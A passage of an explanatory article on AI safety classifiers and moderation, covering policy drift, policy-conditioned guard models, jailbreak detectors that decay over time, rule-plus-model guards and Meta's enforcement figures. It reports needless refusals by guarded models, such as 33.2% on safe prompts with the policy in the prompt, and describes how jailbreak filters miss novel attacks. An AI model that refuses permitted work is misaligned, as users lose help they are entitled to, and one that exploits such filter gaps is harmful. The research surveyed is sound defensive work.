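| WildGuard, PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.906 → 0.932 | 38% | 12.0% → 6.7% |
| Beaver, WildGuardMix | 0.898 → 0.933 | 55% | 0.5% → 2.8% |
| Llama Guard 3, WildGuardMix | 0.923 → 0.943 | 35% | 4.1% → 2.6% |
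| WildGuard, WildGuardMix | 0.932 → 0.945 | 29% | 3.8% → 2.6% |

Agreement rose in all six cases, and it rose most where the classifier started out worst. In the best case, the add-on also made the system block almost five times as many harmless items. Separate estimators performed better than a single one in all 60 paired comparisons.

A judge model, GPT-5-Nano, supplied the policy labels used to train the estimators and compute the scores in the table, so the add-on teaches a classifier that judge's reading of the policy, including its mistakes. The judge's kappa with the datasets' human labels was 0.84 on PKU-SafeRLHF and 0.77 on WildGuardMix. When the researchers rescored the results against the human labels, the correction generally moved agreement with people towards the judge's own level, which was 92 to 93%. Two of the six combinations had started above that level, and the correction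 lowered their agreement.

The closest thing to a rule change in the study was an added clause that made it a violation for an assistant to agree to help with a harmful request, even if the reply contained nothing harmful. Beaver and Llama Guard 3 had not been trained on this rule, and their recall on it was about 12 points lower on PKU-SafeRLHF than on the rules they had been trained on. The add-on reduced that gap to within 1.8 points for each classifier, but a gap remained on WildGuardMix. WildGuard, which had been trained on the rule, did not benefit from the add-on.

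After a policy change, a company would still need examples labelled under the new policy to train the estimators. The add-on saves it from retraining the classifier, but retraining is probably a smaller job than labelling if people do the labelling. The add-on also needs access to the classifier's internal state, so it won't work fully with a classifier that returns only a verdict or a score.

### The drift alarm and its repairs

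The same estimates can be used to monitor new inputs without new labels. The system counts items with signs of error, separately for "safe" and "unsafe" verdicts, and raises an alarm when either count stays above its usual level. Tracking how many items the classifier blocks would be less useful, because harmful items that get through do not raise that number.

To test the alarm, the researchers left ten categories of harm out of the estimators' training. They then added items from one category at a time to WildGuardMix traffic, gradually raising that category's share from 0 to 30%. The alarm went off in all 100 runs, typically when the new category made up 11.5% of the traffic, but it also went off in 14 of 90 runs with no drift. A standard statistical test on the classifier's scores also detected all 100 cases, at an only slightly higher typical share of 13.4%, but raised no false alarms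 in 90 runs.

After an alarm, the system obtains 300 labels, updates its estimators and tests them on another 300 labelled items. It accepts the update if recall and over-blocking are no more than 5 percentage points worse than before the drift. If four attempts fail, it leaves the problem for fine-tuning. The system repaired 79 of 100 drift episodes within the budget, using a median of 600 labels. It repaired 87 when given every available label.

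A system counted as "repaired" if it passed the test after the update, whether or not the update helped. Recall improved in only 44 of the 79 repairs, and the median change across all 79 was 1.4 points. The recall figures had a standard error of 3 to 7 points, about as large as the tolerance, so some updates could have passed or failed by chance.

The alarm also became less sensitive as attacks accumulated. The researchers ran five sequences in which each repaired attack became part of normal traffic before the next one began. In two of them, the last attack raised no alarm. All the drift was simulated, with one new category at a time, and real traffic may change in messier ways.

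### Classifiers that read the policy

In principle, a policy-conditioned classifier needs no retraining when a rule changes. With OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, released in October 2025, a developer changes the rule by editing the policy text the model reads.

The model is based on Safety Reasoner, an internal tool that OpenAI trained by rewarding it for matching human experts' judgements about policies. When OpenAI launches a new product, it often starts with a strict policy and relaxes it as it learns more about the risks. This would be awkward if each revision required a new classifier. In some launches, safety reasoning used up to 16% of the total computing power.

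OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) tests how well the models keep several policies apart. Each model receives a text and multiple policies at once, and an answer counts as correct only if the model gets the text right under every policy. The table compares the results with F1 scores on two public test sets:

| Model | Several policies, all correct | OpenAI's 2022 test set (F1) | ToxicChat (F1) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
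| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% | 82.9% | 79.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b, the general model it is based on | 32.5% | 80.4% | 76.7% |
| GPT-5 with reasoning | 43.2% | 79.8% | 81.0% |
| Safety Reasoner | 52.2% | 82.8% | 81.3% |

The 46.3% understates the model's accuracy on each policy. A model that is right 90% of the time on each of seven policies, with independent errors, would get all seven right only 48% of the time. OpenAI doesn't report how many policies it used, so nobody can calculate the accuracy per policy from this figure. The comparison between models is more informative. The extra training added 14 points on the multi-policy test but less than 3 on either public set, so it seems to help most when a model has to keep different rules apart.

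OpenAI also reports that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still do better than gpt-oss-safeguard, and recommends considering such a classifier for complex risks. Reading and reasoning take time and computing power, so OpenAI uses small classifiers to choose what its policy reader examines. The written reasoning can also be wrong and may mention rules that are not in the policy, so a moderator shouldn't treat it as a reliable record of why the model reached its verdict.

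### The same image under different policies

If most items in an ordinary safety test are obviously harmful or obviously harmless, a model can score well without using the policy, by relying on its own idea of harm. *PolicyShiftGuard* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2026) introduces PolicyShiftBench, a benchmark designed so that this strategy fails. It pairs each image with several policies, and 262 of the 265 images violate some policies but are allowed under others. A photograph of a naked body in a medical textbook might be allowed under a policy for medical education but violate one for a family site.

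The benchmark has 2,000 combinations of images and policies. Each set of instructions contains seven policies, covering nudity, violence, regulated goods, brands, cultural sensitivity, privacy and text within images. An image is unsafe if it breaks any of them. Three AI models recorded facts about each image, such as whether it shows a real weapon or a medical setting. A majority vote settled each fact, and a program applied the policies to those facts to produce the labels. Because these are fact labels, the program can produce new ones when a policy changes, without anyone looking at the images again.

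Song and colleagues score the models by F1 and by a measure they call the Policy Shift Score. The Policy Shift Score uses pairs of questions about the same image and the same kind of risk that have opposite correct answers. A model gets credit for a pair only if it answers both questions correctly, so a model that always gives the same verdict on an image scores zero, however well it recognises harm.

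| Model | F1 | Policy Shift Score |
|---|---:|---:|
| Llama Guard 4 | 19.6 | 1.6 |
| GuardReasoner-VL-3B | 59.2 | 3.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 49.4 | 27.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 57.8 | 45.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 70.6 | 50.6 |
| PolicyShiftGuard-7B | 76.9 | 72.1 |

About half the correct answers are "unsafe", so a model that flagged everything would have an F1 of about 67. GuardReasoner's F1 of 59.2 is therefore not evidence of skill, and judging by its Policy Shift Score, it almost never changed its verdict when the policy required it to. The dedicated safety filters had worse Policy Shift Scores than the large general-purpose models.

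PolicyShiftGuard-7B is the researchers' own model. They trained it on pairs in which one policy blocks an image and another allows it, with a penalty of

max(0, m − (score under the blocking policy − score under the allowing policy))

The score is the model's score for "unsafe", and m is a margin. The penalty is zero only when the score under the blocking policy is at least m higher than under the other policy. A model that ignores the policy gives the same score under both, so it always incurs the full penalty. When the model was trained on the same examples without this penalty, its F1 was 59.2 instead of 76.9.

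Half of the benchmark uses policies from the family PolicyShiftGuard was trained on, and the other half uses new ones. The model's F1 fell from 86.8 on the familiar policies to 67.0 on the new ones, below Gemini 3 Flash's 74.2. But its Policy Shift Score fell only from 73.8 to 70.4, still well above Gemini's 55.9. The model seems better at responding to differences between policies than at applying an unfamiliar policy correctly. People who took the same test were right 88 to 90% of the time, so some of the labels are probably debatable.

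### Newly banned and newly allowed content

Bai, He and colleagues (2026), in *SingGuard*, measured separately how a model handles new bans and new permissions. Their model, from the Chinese company Ant Group, checks text and images against a list of rules that it receives each time. They compared it with Qwen3-VL-8B, a general-purpose model, on 2,000 examples, 500 of each kind:

| Usual label → label under the supplied rules | Qwen3-VL-8B | SingGuard, with reasoning |
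|---|---:|---:|
| Unsafe → unsafe | 52.4% | 75.8% |
| Safe → safe | 94.4% | 91.6% |
| Unsafe → safe | 73.8% | 72.2% |
| Safe → unsafe | 38.0% | 57.0% |
| Average accuracy | 64.7% | 74.2% |

All of the improvement came from content that the model should block, and SingGuard did slightly worse than the general-purpose model on content that it should allow. SingGuard still missed 43% of newly banned content, the hardest category for both models. A company that bans something most people consider harmless should therefore test the new rule before relying on a model to enforce it. Meta's revision mostly poses the opposite problem, because a model has to allow posts that it may have learned to treat as hateful. SingGuard got more than a quarter of such cases wrong.

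Reasoning raised SingGuard's average accuracy only slightly here, from 72.0% to 74.2%, but increased the time per item from 0.43 to 7.28 seconds.

The small yes/no classifier in *Shieldstral* answers without writing out any reasoning. Its training pairs the same text with different questions. For example, a text about setting fire to a house while people sleep gets a "yes" for physical violence and a "no" for a related category that it doesn't fit. This makes it harder for the model to succeed by recognising harm in general. On a test with categories defined differently from those in training, the classifier had an F1 of 91.3%, compared with 94.1% for the smaller gpt-oss-safeguard model.

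These scores are much higher than those on PolicyShiftBench, partly because the task is easier. The test covers one category at a time, and most of its categories are familiar kinds of harm with new names and boundaries, with nothing like a ban on kissing.

The evidence suggests that policy-conditioned classifiers can apply a new rule much sooner than classifiers that must be retrained, but that they often still label content by the standard of harm they learned in training. On the day Meta's revision took effect, a moderator with such a classifier could have pasted in the new text. The moderator would still have needed a few hundred posts labelled under the new policy, especially posts whose labels had changed, to check whether the classifier followed it.

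### Why no policy text can update an outcome target

A policy text can define which events count as losses, but the definition contains no information about how often they happen. When banks start holding transfers, the marketplace's definition of a loss stays the same, but the loss rate falls from 10% to 2%. A classifier can't learn the new rate from the definition. The marketplace could add a sentence such as "only 2% of these messages now lead to a loss" to the policy, but it would first have to measure the rate.

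Changing a definition can still make old outcome labels wrong. If the marketplace decides that a buyer who gets a refund has not lost money, it can apply the new definition to its old records, as long as they include refunds. It then has to retrain or at least recalibrate the loss classifier. Similarly, AI developers who change what their judge model counts as harmful can run it again on the stored answers.

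If the model behind the filter changes, the stored answers themselves are out of date. In tests by Luo and colleagues, Mistral gave harmful answers to the same reworded requests more than twice as often as Llama. A company that switched between them would need new outcome labels for every prompt, even if its policy stayed the same. It could run the prompts on the new model and have those labels within hours, while the marketplace has to wait for buyers to gain or lose money.

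### How quickly safety classifiers go out of date

Researchers have measured the effect of new inputs more often than the effect of changing outcomes. Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) collected 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless requests from February to December 2023 for *JailbreaksOverTime*. They trained a detector on the first month of data and left it unchanged. Its miss rate rose from 0.2% to 5.5% over the following nine months.

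To address this, the researchers retrained the detector every week on its own predictions. The detector labels the week's new prompts, and the researchers add them to the training data as if the labels were correct. With the false-positive rate held at 0.1%, this cut the average miss rate from 4% to 0.3% and needed no human labels after the first month. It worked as well as having people label all the data. The researchers attribute this to jailbreaks changing slowly. When a new jailbreak resembles earlier ones, the detector recognises it, learns its new features and can then detect the next variation.

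The method fails when an attack is completely new, because the detector labels it harmless and then trains on the wrong label. Piet and colleagues added an outcome-based check to catch such attacks. It separates the jailbreak from the harmful question, attaches it to other questions that a model should refuse, and tests whether the model answers them. This check missed more attacks overall (4.1%, with 1% false positives), but it caught some that the self-trained detector had missed.

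Both parts of the study assume that the correct label for a prompt never changes. After a rule change, weekly self-training would do harm, because the detector would keep labelling new prompts under the old rule, with more confidence each week. The timeline is also partly artificial, because the researchers sampled many of the jailbreaks according to their popularity on a website. Attacks have also changed a lot since 2023.

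A classifier can also do badly from its first day in use on inputs unlike its training data. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) trained detectors of malicious prompts on 18 datasets. A detector that took Llama-3.1-8B's internal state as input had an AUROC of 0.996 on new prompts from the same datasets. When Fomin left each dataset out of training in turn and tested on it, the AUROC fell to 0.912. Across four models, the gap ranged from 8.0 to 16.5 points.

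One cause of the gap is that many of the datasets contain only malicious or only harmless prompts, so a detector can do well by recognising which dataset a prompt comes from. Another classifier could identify the source dataset 96.6% of the time. Standard methods for reducing a model's dependence on the source did not close the gap. Fomin measured differences between datasets, not changes over time, but new traffic is also a source absent from the detector's training data. A developer who relies on the 0.996 figure may blame drift for errors that the detector was making from the start.

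### When the classifier gives no sign of failing

Some classifiers take another model's internal numbers, called embeddings, as their input. Updating that model can change the embeddings even if the users' messages stay the same. Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) simulated this in *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust* by adding small disturbances to the embeddings of online comments. A toxicity classifier's AUROC fell from about 0.85 to 0.50, the level of guessing, but its average confidence fell by only 14%. Its confidence was above 0.8 in 72% of its errors.

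This is good evidence that a classifier can fail without becoming less confident. It is weaker evidence about real updates, which are not random disturbances, as Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge. The simulated disturbances may also have been larger than the paper suggests. It describes a disturbance of 0.02 as a turn of about 1 degree. But under its formula for random noise, 0.02 in each of 896 dimensions adds up to a length of about 0.6, which would turn an embedding of length 1 by roughly 30 degrees. Sahoo and colleagues want developers to retrain such a classifier after every model update. If most real updates do less damage than the simulated ones, it may be enough to retest the classifier each time and retrain it when it fails.

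Monitoring a classifier's confidence is useful when correct labels arrive late. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) notes that a classifier whose accuracy has dropped from 95% to 80% produces no error signal until someone supplies labels. The paper proposes alarms that detect changes in the classifier's scores, and notes that they do not detect a loss of accuracy. In its tests, the new data were mostly harmful prompts and the reference data were harmless, so an alarm could respond to the larger share of harmful prompts as well as to unfamiliar wording.

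A score alarm at the marketplace might go off during the December rush because people are writing about gifts and delivery dates, even though the classifier is working normally. It would not go off when the banks start holding transfers, because the messages and their scores stay the same. The marketplace can detect that change only from new outcomes, so it still needs its random deliveries.

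## Combining rules, learned models and outcome data

A marketplace that has a written payment rule and a record of buyers' losses can use both. The rule can serve as a fixed check, as a source of training labels, or as a limit on what an outcome model may do. Its place in the system determines which mistakes the other parts can still correct.

### Fixed rules that override a model

Some checks need no prediction because they compare an item with a list. Before a bank sends a payment, its software compares the recipient with official sanctions lists, and a confirmed match stops the payment regardless of its fraud score. Online platforms compare a digital fingerprint of each uploaded image with the fingerprints of known illegal images. Anything that doesn't match goes to the learned model.

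*Herding End-to-End Autonomous Driving via Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guards* (2026) describes the same arrangement in a car. A guard sits between the driving model and the controls and applies five safety rules. The rules set an upper limit on a single number, throttle minus brake. If the limit is −0.3 and the model outputs 0.2, the guard sends −0.3, the closest permitted value. If the model's command breaks no rule, the guard passes it on unchanged.

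Fixed rules are easy to test, and persuasive wording can't override a lookup. They usually fail because they don't cover a case. An edited image may have a new fingerprint, and a sanctioned company can trade under another name. The driving guard relies on traffic facts computed by the driving system, so if the system fails to detect a red light, the guard probably won't brake for it. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026) points out that some supposedly deterministic guardrails for AI agents still use a language model to write or carry out the rules. Before that paper, it was unclear how many of a real deployment's requirements fixed rules could cover.

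The entries on a blocklist can come from outcome data. If victims report the bank account numbers that scammers gave them, the marketplace can block any later message that contains one of those numbers. This stops repeat offenders with almost no false positives, but only after someone has lost money, and only until the scammer opens a new account.

### Models that detect elements and logic that combines them

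Most rules have elements that a lookup can't settle, such as whether a message "asks" for outside payment. In von Cossel's tests on German hate-speech law, a language model labeled each element yes or no, and a program combined the labels. Newer systems often pass probabilities into the logic instead, so a doubtful element counts less than a clear one.

*R²-Guard* (Kang and Li, 2024) starts with existing classifiers that score a text for categories such as self-harm and for being unsafe overall. It adds rules that connect the categories, such as "self-harm instructions imply self-harm" and "self-harm implies unsafe", and each rule has a weight, w. For every combination of true and false values, the system computes a likelihood from the scores and multiplies it by e^w for each rule the combination satisfies.

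Suppose the marketplace's classifiers give a message a score of 0.8 for "requests a bank transfer" and 0.4 for "breaks the payment rule". The marketplace adds the rule that a request for a bank transfer implies a violation, with a weight of 1.61, so e^w is 5:

| Bank transfer | Violation | From the scores | After the rule |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Yes | Yes | 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32 | 1.60 |
| Yes | No | 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48 | 0.48 |
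| No | Yes | 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08 | 0.40 |
| No | No | 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12 | 0.60 |

Only the second row contradicts the rule, so it is the only one not multiplied. The probability of a violation rises from 0.4 to (1.60 + 0.40) / 3.08, or 0.65.

On six test sets, R²-Guard had an average area under the precision–recall curve of 0.869. Taking the highest score from the same underlying classifiers, without logical rules, gave 0.816, so the rules do seem to improve performance. Kang and Li also report that R²-Guard caught 98.7% of harmful prompts under several jailbreak attacks, compared with 74.7% for the version without the rules. That comparison is harder to interpret because the test set contained only harmful prompts, so it doesn't show how many harmless prompts each filter would flag at the same threshold.

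People had to write R²-Guard's rules by hand. *ShieldAgent* (Chen, Kang and Li, 2025) uses a language model to extract rules from laws and company policies, split vague ones into checkable parts and merge duplicates. The system then groups the rules by the action they govern, so when an AI agent tries to delete data, for example, ShieldAgent checks only the rules relevant to deletion. It found 90.1% of the violated rules, with a false-positive rate of 4.8%. Human experts can review the extracted rules, which seems wise, because an error in extracting a rule would affect every later decision about the action the rule governs.

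Chatterji, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PL-Guard*, compared logic with a judge model that reads the whole policy. Their system estimates the probability of 16 facts about a request and a draft answer, such as whether the request concerns weapons and whether the answer gives steps. A logic program combines these into probabilities for specific kinds of failure. If any of the rules for unsafe answers scores above 0.5, the system tells the model to refuse or rewrite. If not, but a rule for needless refusals does, it tells the model to answer helpfully. The researchers tested four methods on 200 unsafe and 250 safe prompts:

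| Method | Harmful help on unsafe prompts | Refusal or needless limits on safe prompts |
|---|---:|---:|
| No safeguard | 22.0% | 2.0% |
| Policy placed in the prompt | 0.0% | 33.2% |
| Judge model | 6.0% | 5.2% |
| PL-Guard | 0.5% | 14.4% |

PL-Guard made 1 error on the unsafe prompts and 36 on the safe ones, while the judge made 12 and 13. Choosing PL-Guard therefore avoids 11 harmful answers but adds 23 needless refusals. On this mix of prompts, PL-Guard is the better choice if a harmful answer is more than about twice as bad as a needless refusal. But Chatterji and colleagues used a single threshold, and a stricter judge might have had a similar balance of errors. The small error counts are also uncertain because another language model graded the answers.

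This design lets developers trace a mistake to its source. One unsafe prompt asked how to obtain another person's official record. PL-Guard gave a probability of 0.060 that the request was harmful and 0.107 that the answer was. The logic multiplied these to get 0.006, so the system let the answer through. The multiplication was correct, but none of the facts the system checked covered the privacy risk. Chatterji and colleagues suggest adding facts about third-party records and the user's authorisation. They concede that the answer was arguably safe, since it directed the user to the proper government office.

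Requiring every element can cause misses, as it can with yes/no answers. If three independent elements each have a probability of 0.75, the product of their probabilities is 0.42, so a classifier with a threshold of 0.5 would let the message through.

Models are still worse than people at identifying policy elements in content and at working out how those elements relate. *RuleSafe-VL* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) broke platform policies into 93 elements and 92 relations between them, such as one rule overriding another. It tested ten models on identifying which elements were present in posts with images, and on working out the relations from the policy text. The best F1 scores (averaged over the possible answers) were 69.3 for elements and 64.8 for relations, compared with 91.2 and 86.7 for human experts. LLaVAGuard, a dedicated safety model, scored 55.9 on elements but only 4.7 on relations.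 Newer models have since overtaken the three leading models in the test, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, so current scores may be higher.

These results support having people write the logic. Experts are affordable for this work because a policy's relations need working out only once per revision, while the elements need checking in every post. Lu and colleagues also found that models often failed to recognise when a post lacked the context needed to decide. The best model's F1 on this was 64.5, compared with 88.9 for the experts. A formula that accepts only "yes" and "no" would hide such cases, so developers need to include a third answer that sends the post to a person.

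### Rules as a source of training labels

Developers can also use rules to label the training data before a classifier exists. Snorkel, a system that Alexander Ratner and colleagues at Stanford published in 2017, made this approach popular. Developers write short programs called labelling functions instead of labelling examples one at a time. Each function votes on the examples it applies to and abstains on the rest. Snorkel estimates how accurate the functions are from how often they agree, much as the Dawid–Skene model does for annotators. It then combines their votes into a probability for each example and trains an ordinary classifier on these probabilities.

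Suppose a marketplace uses two labeling functions. One votes "violation" when a message contains a bank account number and is right 90% of the time. The other votes "allowed" when a message contains a link to the marketplace's own checkout and is right 70% of the time. If 10% of messages break the rule, the odds of a violation start at 1 to 9. For a message that contains both, the first vote multiplies the odds by 0.9/0.1 and the second by 0.3/0.7, which gives odds of 0.43 and a training label of 0.30.

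A few functions can label a million messages overnight. A classifier trained on those labels can also catch messages that the functions miss. If messages with account numbers often contain the phrase "friends and family rate", the classifier can learn to flag messages with that phrase even when they have no account number.

The failures come from blind spots the functions share. If no function covers "cash on collection is fine too", the classifier has little chance of learning that it breaks the rule. Two functions that both match the word "bank" will agree constantly, and unless the developers model that link, Snorkel will count the agreement as evidence that both are accurate. A test set labelled by the same functions will hide these failures, as with the keyword-tagged safety datasets that *Protect* criticises, so people need to label the test set separately, even if they label nothing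 else.

R²-Guard uses a related idea to set its rule weights without any real examples. Kang and Li generate sets of random category scores and discard contradictory ones, such as a set with a high score for self-harm instructions but a low score for self-harm. They label each remaining set unsafe if any category scores above 0.5. On the two datasets they compared, weights learned from this artificial data worked about as well as weights learned from real examples. The artificial data only had to set the weights between categories, because the underlying classifiers had already learned from real text.

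### Filling in labels where experts agree

Experts' past decisions can also supply labels. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, 2018) studied a child-abuse hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Call workers decide which calls are investigated, so nobody learns the outcome of the others. If workers almost never send a certain kind of call for investigation, weighting can't correct for the missing outcomes. The paper proposed trusting the workers' judgment in those cases and recording the missing outcomes as negative. On the county's real data, this didn't change overall ranking performance, probably because few calls were so clear-cut.

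De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues (2021), in *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support*, extended the method to outcomes that are recorded but too narrow. The county's deployed model predicts whether a child will be placed outside the home. Many children at risk stay with their families and get other help, so a model trained on placement can give them low scores. The newer method works as follows:

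1. Train a model to predict the experts' decisions from the recorded features, and calibrate it.
2. Select the cases where it gives the decision actually made a probability above 95%.
3. Drop the cases where that confidence depends too heavily on a few experts.
4. For the cases that remain, use the experts' decision as the label. For all others, keep the observed outcome. Train the final model on these merged labels.

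The third step is needed because only one worker handles each call. If the same person takes most calls on Sunday nights, the model may be predicting that person's habits rather than a consensus. The researchers therefore estimate how much each prediction would change if one worker's past decisions counted slightly more. In the hotline study, they kept a case if the influence was spread over several workers and at least 80% of it pushed towards the predicted decision. They also kept cases where every worker's influence was negligible.

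They tested the method on 46,544 calls from 2010 to 2014, before the county had deployed a model. Besides placement within two years, they checked two results that had not been used to train any of the models: whether the investigator found the allegations substantiated, and whether the family was offered services. They looked at the top-scoring quarter of the calls that workers had sent for investigation. The model trained on placement alone did poorly on the two additional results. The model trained on workers' decisions did much better on these but far worse on placement. Training on merged labels considerably improved precision on the two additional results while keeping most of the performance on placement.

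This result is encouraging, but the test could include only investigated calls, so it doesn't measure how well the model scores the others. Substantiation and services also depend on the judgement of social workers, who may share the call workers' views about which families need attention, and part of the improvement could reflect those shared views. De-Arteaga and colleagues did check for one kind of racial bias. Among the top-scoring quarter of all calls, 50.0% involved a Black child under the merged labels, compared with 48.8% under placement alone and 51.9% under workers' decisions, so merging changed the racial make-up very little.

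The method depends on agreement being a sign of correctness. To see what happens when it isn't, the researchers simulated 20 experts deciding which emergency patients need priority. The observed outcome was hospital admission, which missed some patients who were elderly or in severe pain:

| Simulated experts | AUROC, outcomes only | AUROC, merged labels |
|---|---:|---:|
| Accurate on most patients, guess on the rest | 0.796 | 0.858 |
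| Half of them turn away every woman | 0.795 | 0.816 |
| All turn away 80% of the women who need priority | 0.795 | 0.807 |
| All turn away every woman | 0.795 | 0.602 |

A bias that affects 80% of decisions does little damage because it never reaches the 95% cut-off. But if every expert rejects every woman, the bias looks like perfect consensus and the method copies it into the labels. A large change in how often the model selects women can be a warning sign, but a justified correction could also cause one. The data alone can't show whether the experts agree because of shared knowledge or shared prejudice.

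The marketplace could use merging for messages that its staff always block, such as requests for gift-card codes. Merging copies the staff's decisions only where several people independently made the same one, unlike labelling every blocked message as harmful. The decisions must come from people, because an automatic filter applies the same rule every time and so its decisions aren't independent.

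### A cheap classifier in front of a policy reader

In areas such as biology and self-harm, OpenAI runs small, fast classifiers before its Safety Reasoner. The Safety Reasoner sorts the content they select into the categories of a detailed taxonomy, and the category determines how the system responds. OpenAI tunes the small classifiers for high recall, because a false alarm at this stage only means that the Safety Reasoner reads something unnecessarily.

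Suppose the marketplace's small classifier selects 250 of 1,000 messages, including 95 of the 100 violations. The policy reader recognises 90% of the violations it examines, so the system catches about 86. Reading all 1,000 messages would catch 90. If a reading costs 100 times as much as a quick classification, the two-stage system costs 26% as much as reading everything but misses four or five more violations.

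Those extra misses are the design's weakness, because the policy reader can't correct a mistake on a message it never receives. A policy change can make this worse. If the marketplace bans requests for buyers' phone numbers, it can add the ban to the reader's policy in a minute, but the small classifier will still select messages about payment, so most requests for phone numbers will never reach the reader. Sending the reader a random sample of unselected messages would reveal the problem.

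OpenAI sometimes runs the Safety Reasoner asynchronously, so users don't have to wait for its verdict. This works for deciding whether to suspend an account, but it is less useful for stopping a single dangerous answer, which the user may have read before the verdict arrives.

### A rule for what to block and an outcome model for the order

Companies often find more violations than their staff can handle. They can then use the written rule to determine which messages they may act on, and an outcome model to decide which of those to review first or how severely to respond.

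In the marketplace's sample, 100 of 1,000 messages break the payment rule, and 10 of those lead to losses. Suppose a classifier finds all 100, but reviewers have time for only 20 and the marketplace delivers the rest. Reviewers who pick 20 at random will prevent 2 losses on average. If the marketplace instead ranks the violations by predicted loss, and the top 20 include 8 of the 10 harmful messages (80% recall), reviewers will prevent 8 losses. These numbers match the earlier example, in which new accounts sent 20 of the messages and caused 8 of the losses.

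| Order of review | Losses prevented | Losses from unreviewed violations | Losses from messages that obey the rule | Total losses left |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Random | 2 | 8 | 5 | 13 |
| Predicted loss, 80% recall | 8 | 2 | 5 | 7 |
| Perfect ranking | 10 | 0 | 5 | 5 |

With $200 at stake in each scam, the ranking saves buyers $1,600 instead of $400 for the same work. It beats random order if the top 20 contain more than 20% of the harmful violations.

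The outcome model can also set the severity of the response. A violation from a new account has an expected loss of 0.40 × $200 = $80, more than the $5 cost of blocking it. The other 80 violations cause 2 losses in total, so each has an expected loss of $5, and blocking it only breaks even. The marketplace could block violations from new accounts and put a warning on the rest.

Once reviewers block the messages from new accounts, the marketplace can't observe the outcomes of those messages, so it still needs to deliver some at random to keep the outcome model up to date.

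### The losses that the rule does not cover

The fourth column of the table has the same five losses in every row, because scams like the empty box don't break the payment rule. Hiring enough reviewers to check all 100 violations would still leave these five losses, a third of the total.

Reviewing rule-abiding messages at random would be a poor use of time, because twenty of the 900 would contain 0.11 harmful ones on average, compared with 0.5 in twenty of the leftover violations. The marketplace needs a pattern to narrow the search. Suppose it uses its loss model to find that 50 of the 900 messages ask the buyer to confirm delivery before opening the parcel, and that 3 of the 5 losses followed such messages. The expected loss is 3/50 × $200 = $12 per message. On cost alone, the marketplace should block all 50, even though none breaks a rule and 47 did no harm.

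### Explaining and appealing a decision

Blocking those 50 messages would be hard to justify to the people who sent them. A seller accused of asking for outside payment can dispute that by pointing to the message, but a seller blocked because their message resembles others that led to losses has no specific claim to dispute. They can promise to send the goods, but the block has prevented the sale that would have shown whether they do. The European Union's Digital Services Act also requires platforms to give reasons when they restrict content. If the reason is a breach of the platform's terms, the platform must name the term, and a loss score of 0.06 doesn't correspond to any.

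Rule-based systems can produce such reasons more easily, though the reasons need checking. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) asks models for a short explanation and exact quotations from the policy. Software can confirm that a quotation appears in the policy, but the models supply it after giving their verdict, so it may be a justification found afterwards. PL-Guard's record is better evidence because it contains the probabilities that produced the recommendation. An appeal could then dispute a specific fact, such as whether the answer contained instructions.

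Predictions are hard to appeal, which is a good reason not to punish people for them but a weaker reason not to use outcome data. The marketplace can turn the pattern into a new rule that sellers must not ask buyers to confirm delivery before opening the parcel. It can announce the rule, cite it in notices and hear appeals about whether a message broke it. If the pattern holds, messages covered by the rules will account for 13 of the 15 losses instead of 10. Unlike a prediction, the rule also gives the 47 harmless senders a way to comply, which is to stop making the request.

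Rewriting rules also has limits. Blocking is worthwhile only if more than 2.5% of such messages lead to losses, and three losses in 50 messages give a 95% confidence interval of roughly 1% to 17% for the true rate. The marketplace would have to wait for more losses before it could be confident, and buyers would bear them. Swindlers can also read the new rule and change their wording. Some patterns are hard to write as rules, as when a model combines a hundred weak signals about timing, prices and account history. When a model flags such a pattern, the marketplace could hold the seller's payment for a few days or show the buyer a warning, since an honest seller can recover from either, and reserve account bans for people who have broken a rule.

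## Measuring policy violations and measuring harm

A filter can enforce a policy perfectly without reducing harm. Suppose the marketplace blocks all 100 messages that ask for outside payment and nothing else, so its precision and recall on the rule are both 100%. If the scammers behind those messages give up, losses fall from 15 to 5. But if they switch to mailing empty boxes, which the rule doesn't cover, losses could stay at 15 even though precision and recall are still 100%.

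To find out whether losses fell, the marketplace has to measure them. It can compare buyers who have the filter with similar buyers who don't. It can run an *outcome audit*, in which it checks what happened to a random sample of buyers, whether or not anyone broke a rule. It can also survey buyers about their experiences. Meta is a useful case because it regularly publishes figures on policy violations, and lawsuits have made some of its internal surveys public.

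### Meta's enforcement figures

*Enforcement precision* is the share of Meta's enforcement actions that were correct under its own policies. According to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026), it averaged around 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram at the end of the first half of 2026. Precision doesn't count the violations that Meta missed, and it would probably rise if Meta acted only on the clearest cases.

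*Prevalence* does reflect missed violations, because it is the share of all content views that are of violating content. Between the last quarter of 2025 and the second quarter of 2026, the prevalence of adult nudity on Facebook fell from 0.10–0.11% to 0.07–0.08%. Violent and graphic content rose from 0.15–0.16% to 0.20–0.21% on Facebook, and from 0.09–0.10% to 0.14–0.15% on Instagram. Prevalence in most other areas stayed about the same.

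Meta attributes the fall in nudity to language models that closed gaps in enforcement, and the rise in violence to real-world events. Both explanations are plausible, but a comparison over time can't test either. Users would see more violence during a war even if moderators worked as well as ever.

Prevalence is a closer measure of harm than precision because it counts what people see, but it still depends on the policy. Meta's *Bullying and Harassment* says that its prevalence figure covers only posts that reviewers can judge without a deeper understanding of context, so it would leave out a private joke that humiliates a classmate. Meta (2026) told a UK parliamentary committee that it could not provide prevalence figures for misinformation in the same way as for content that violates its standards.

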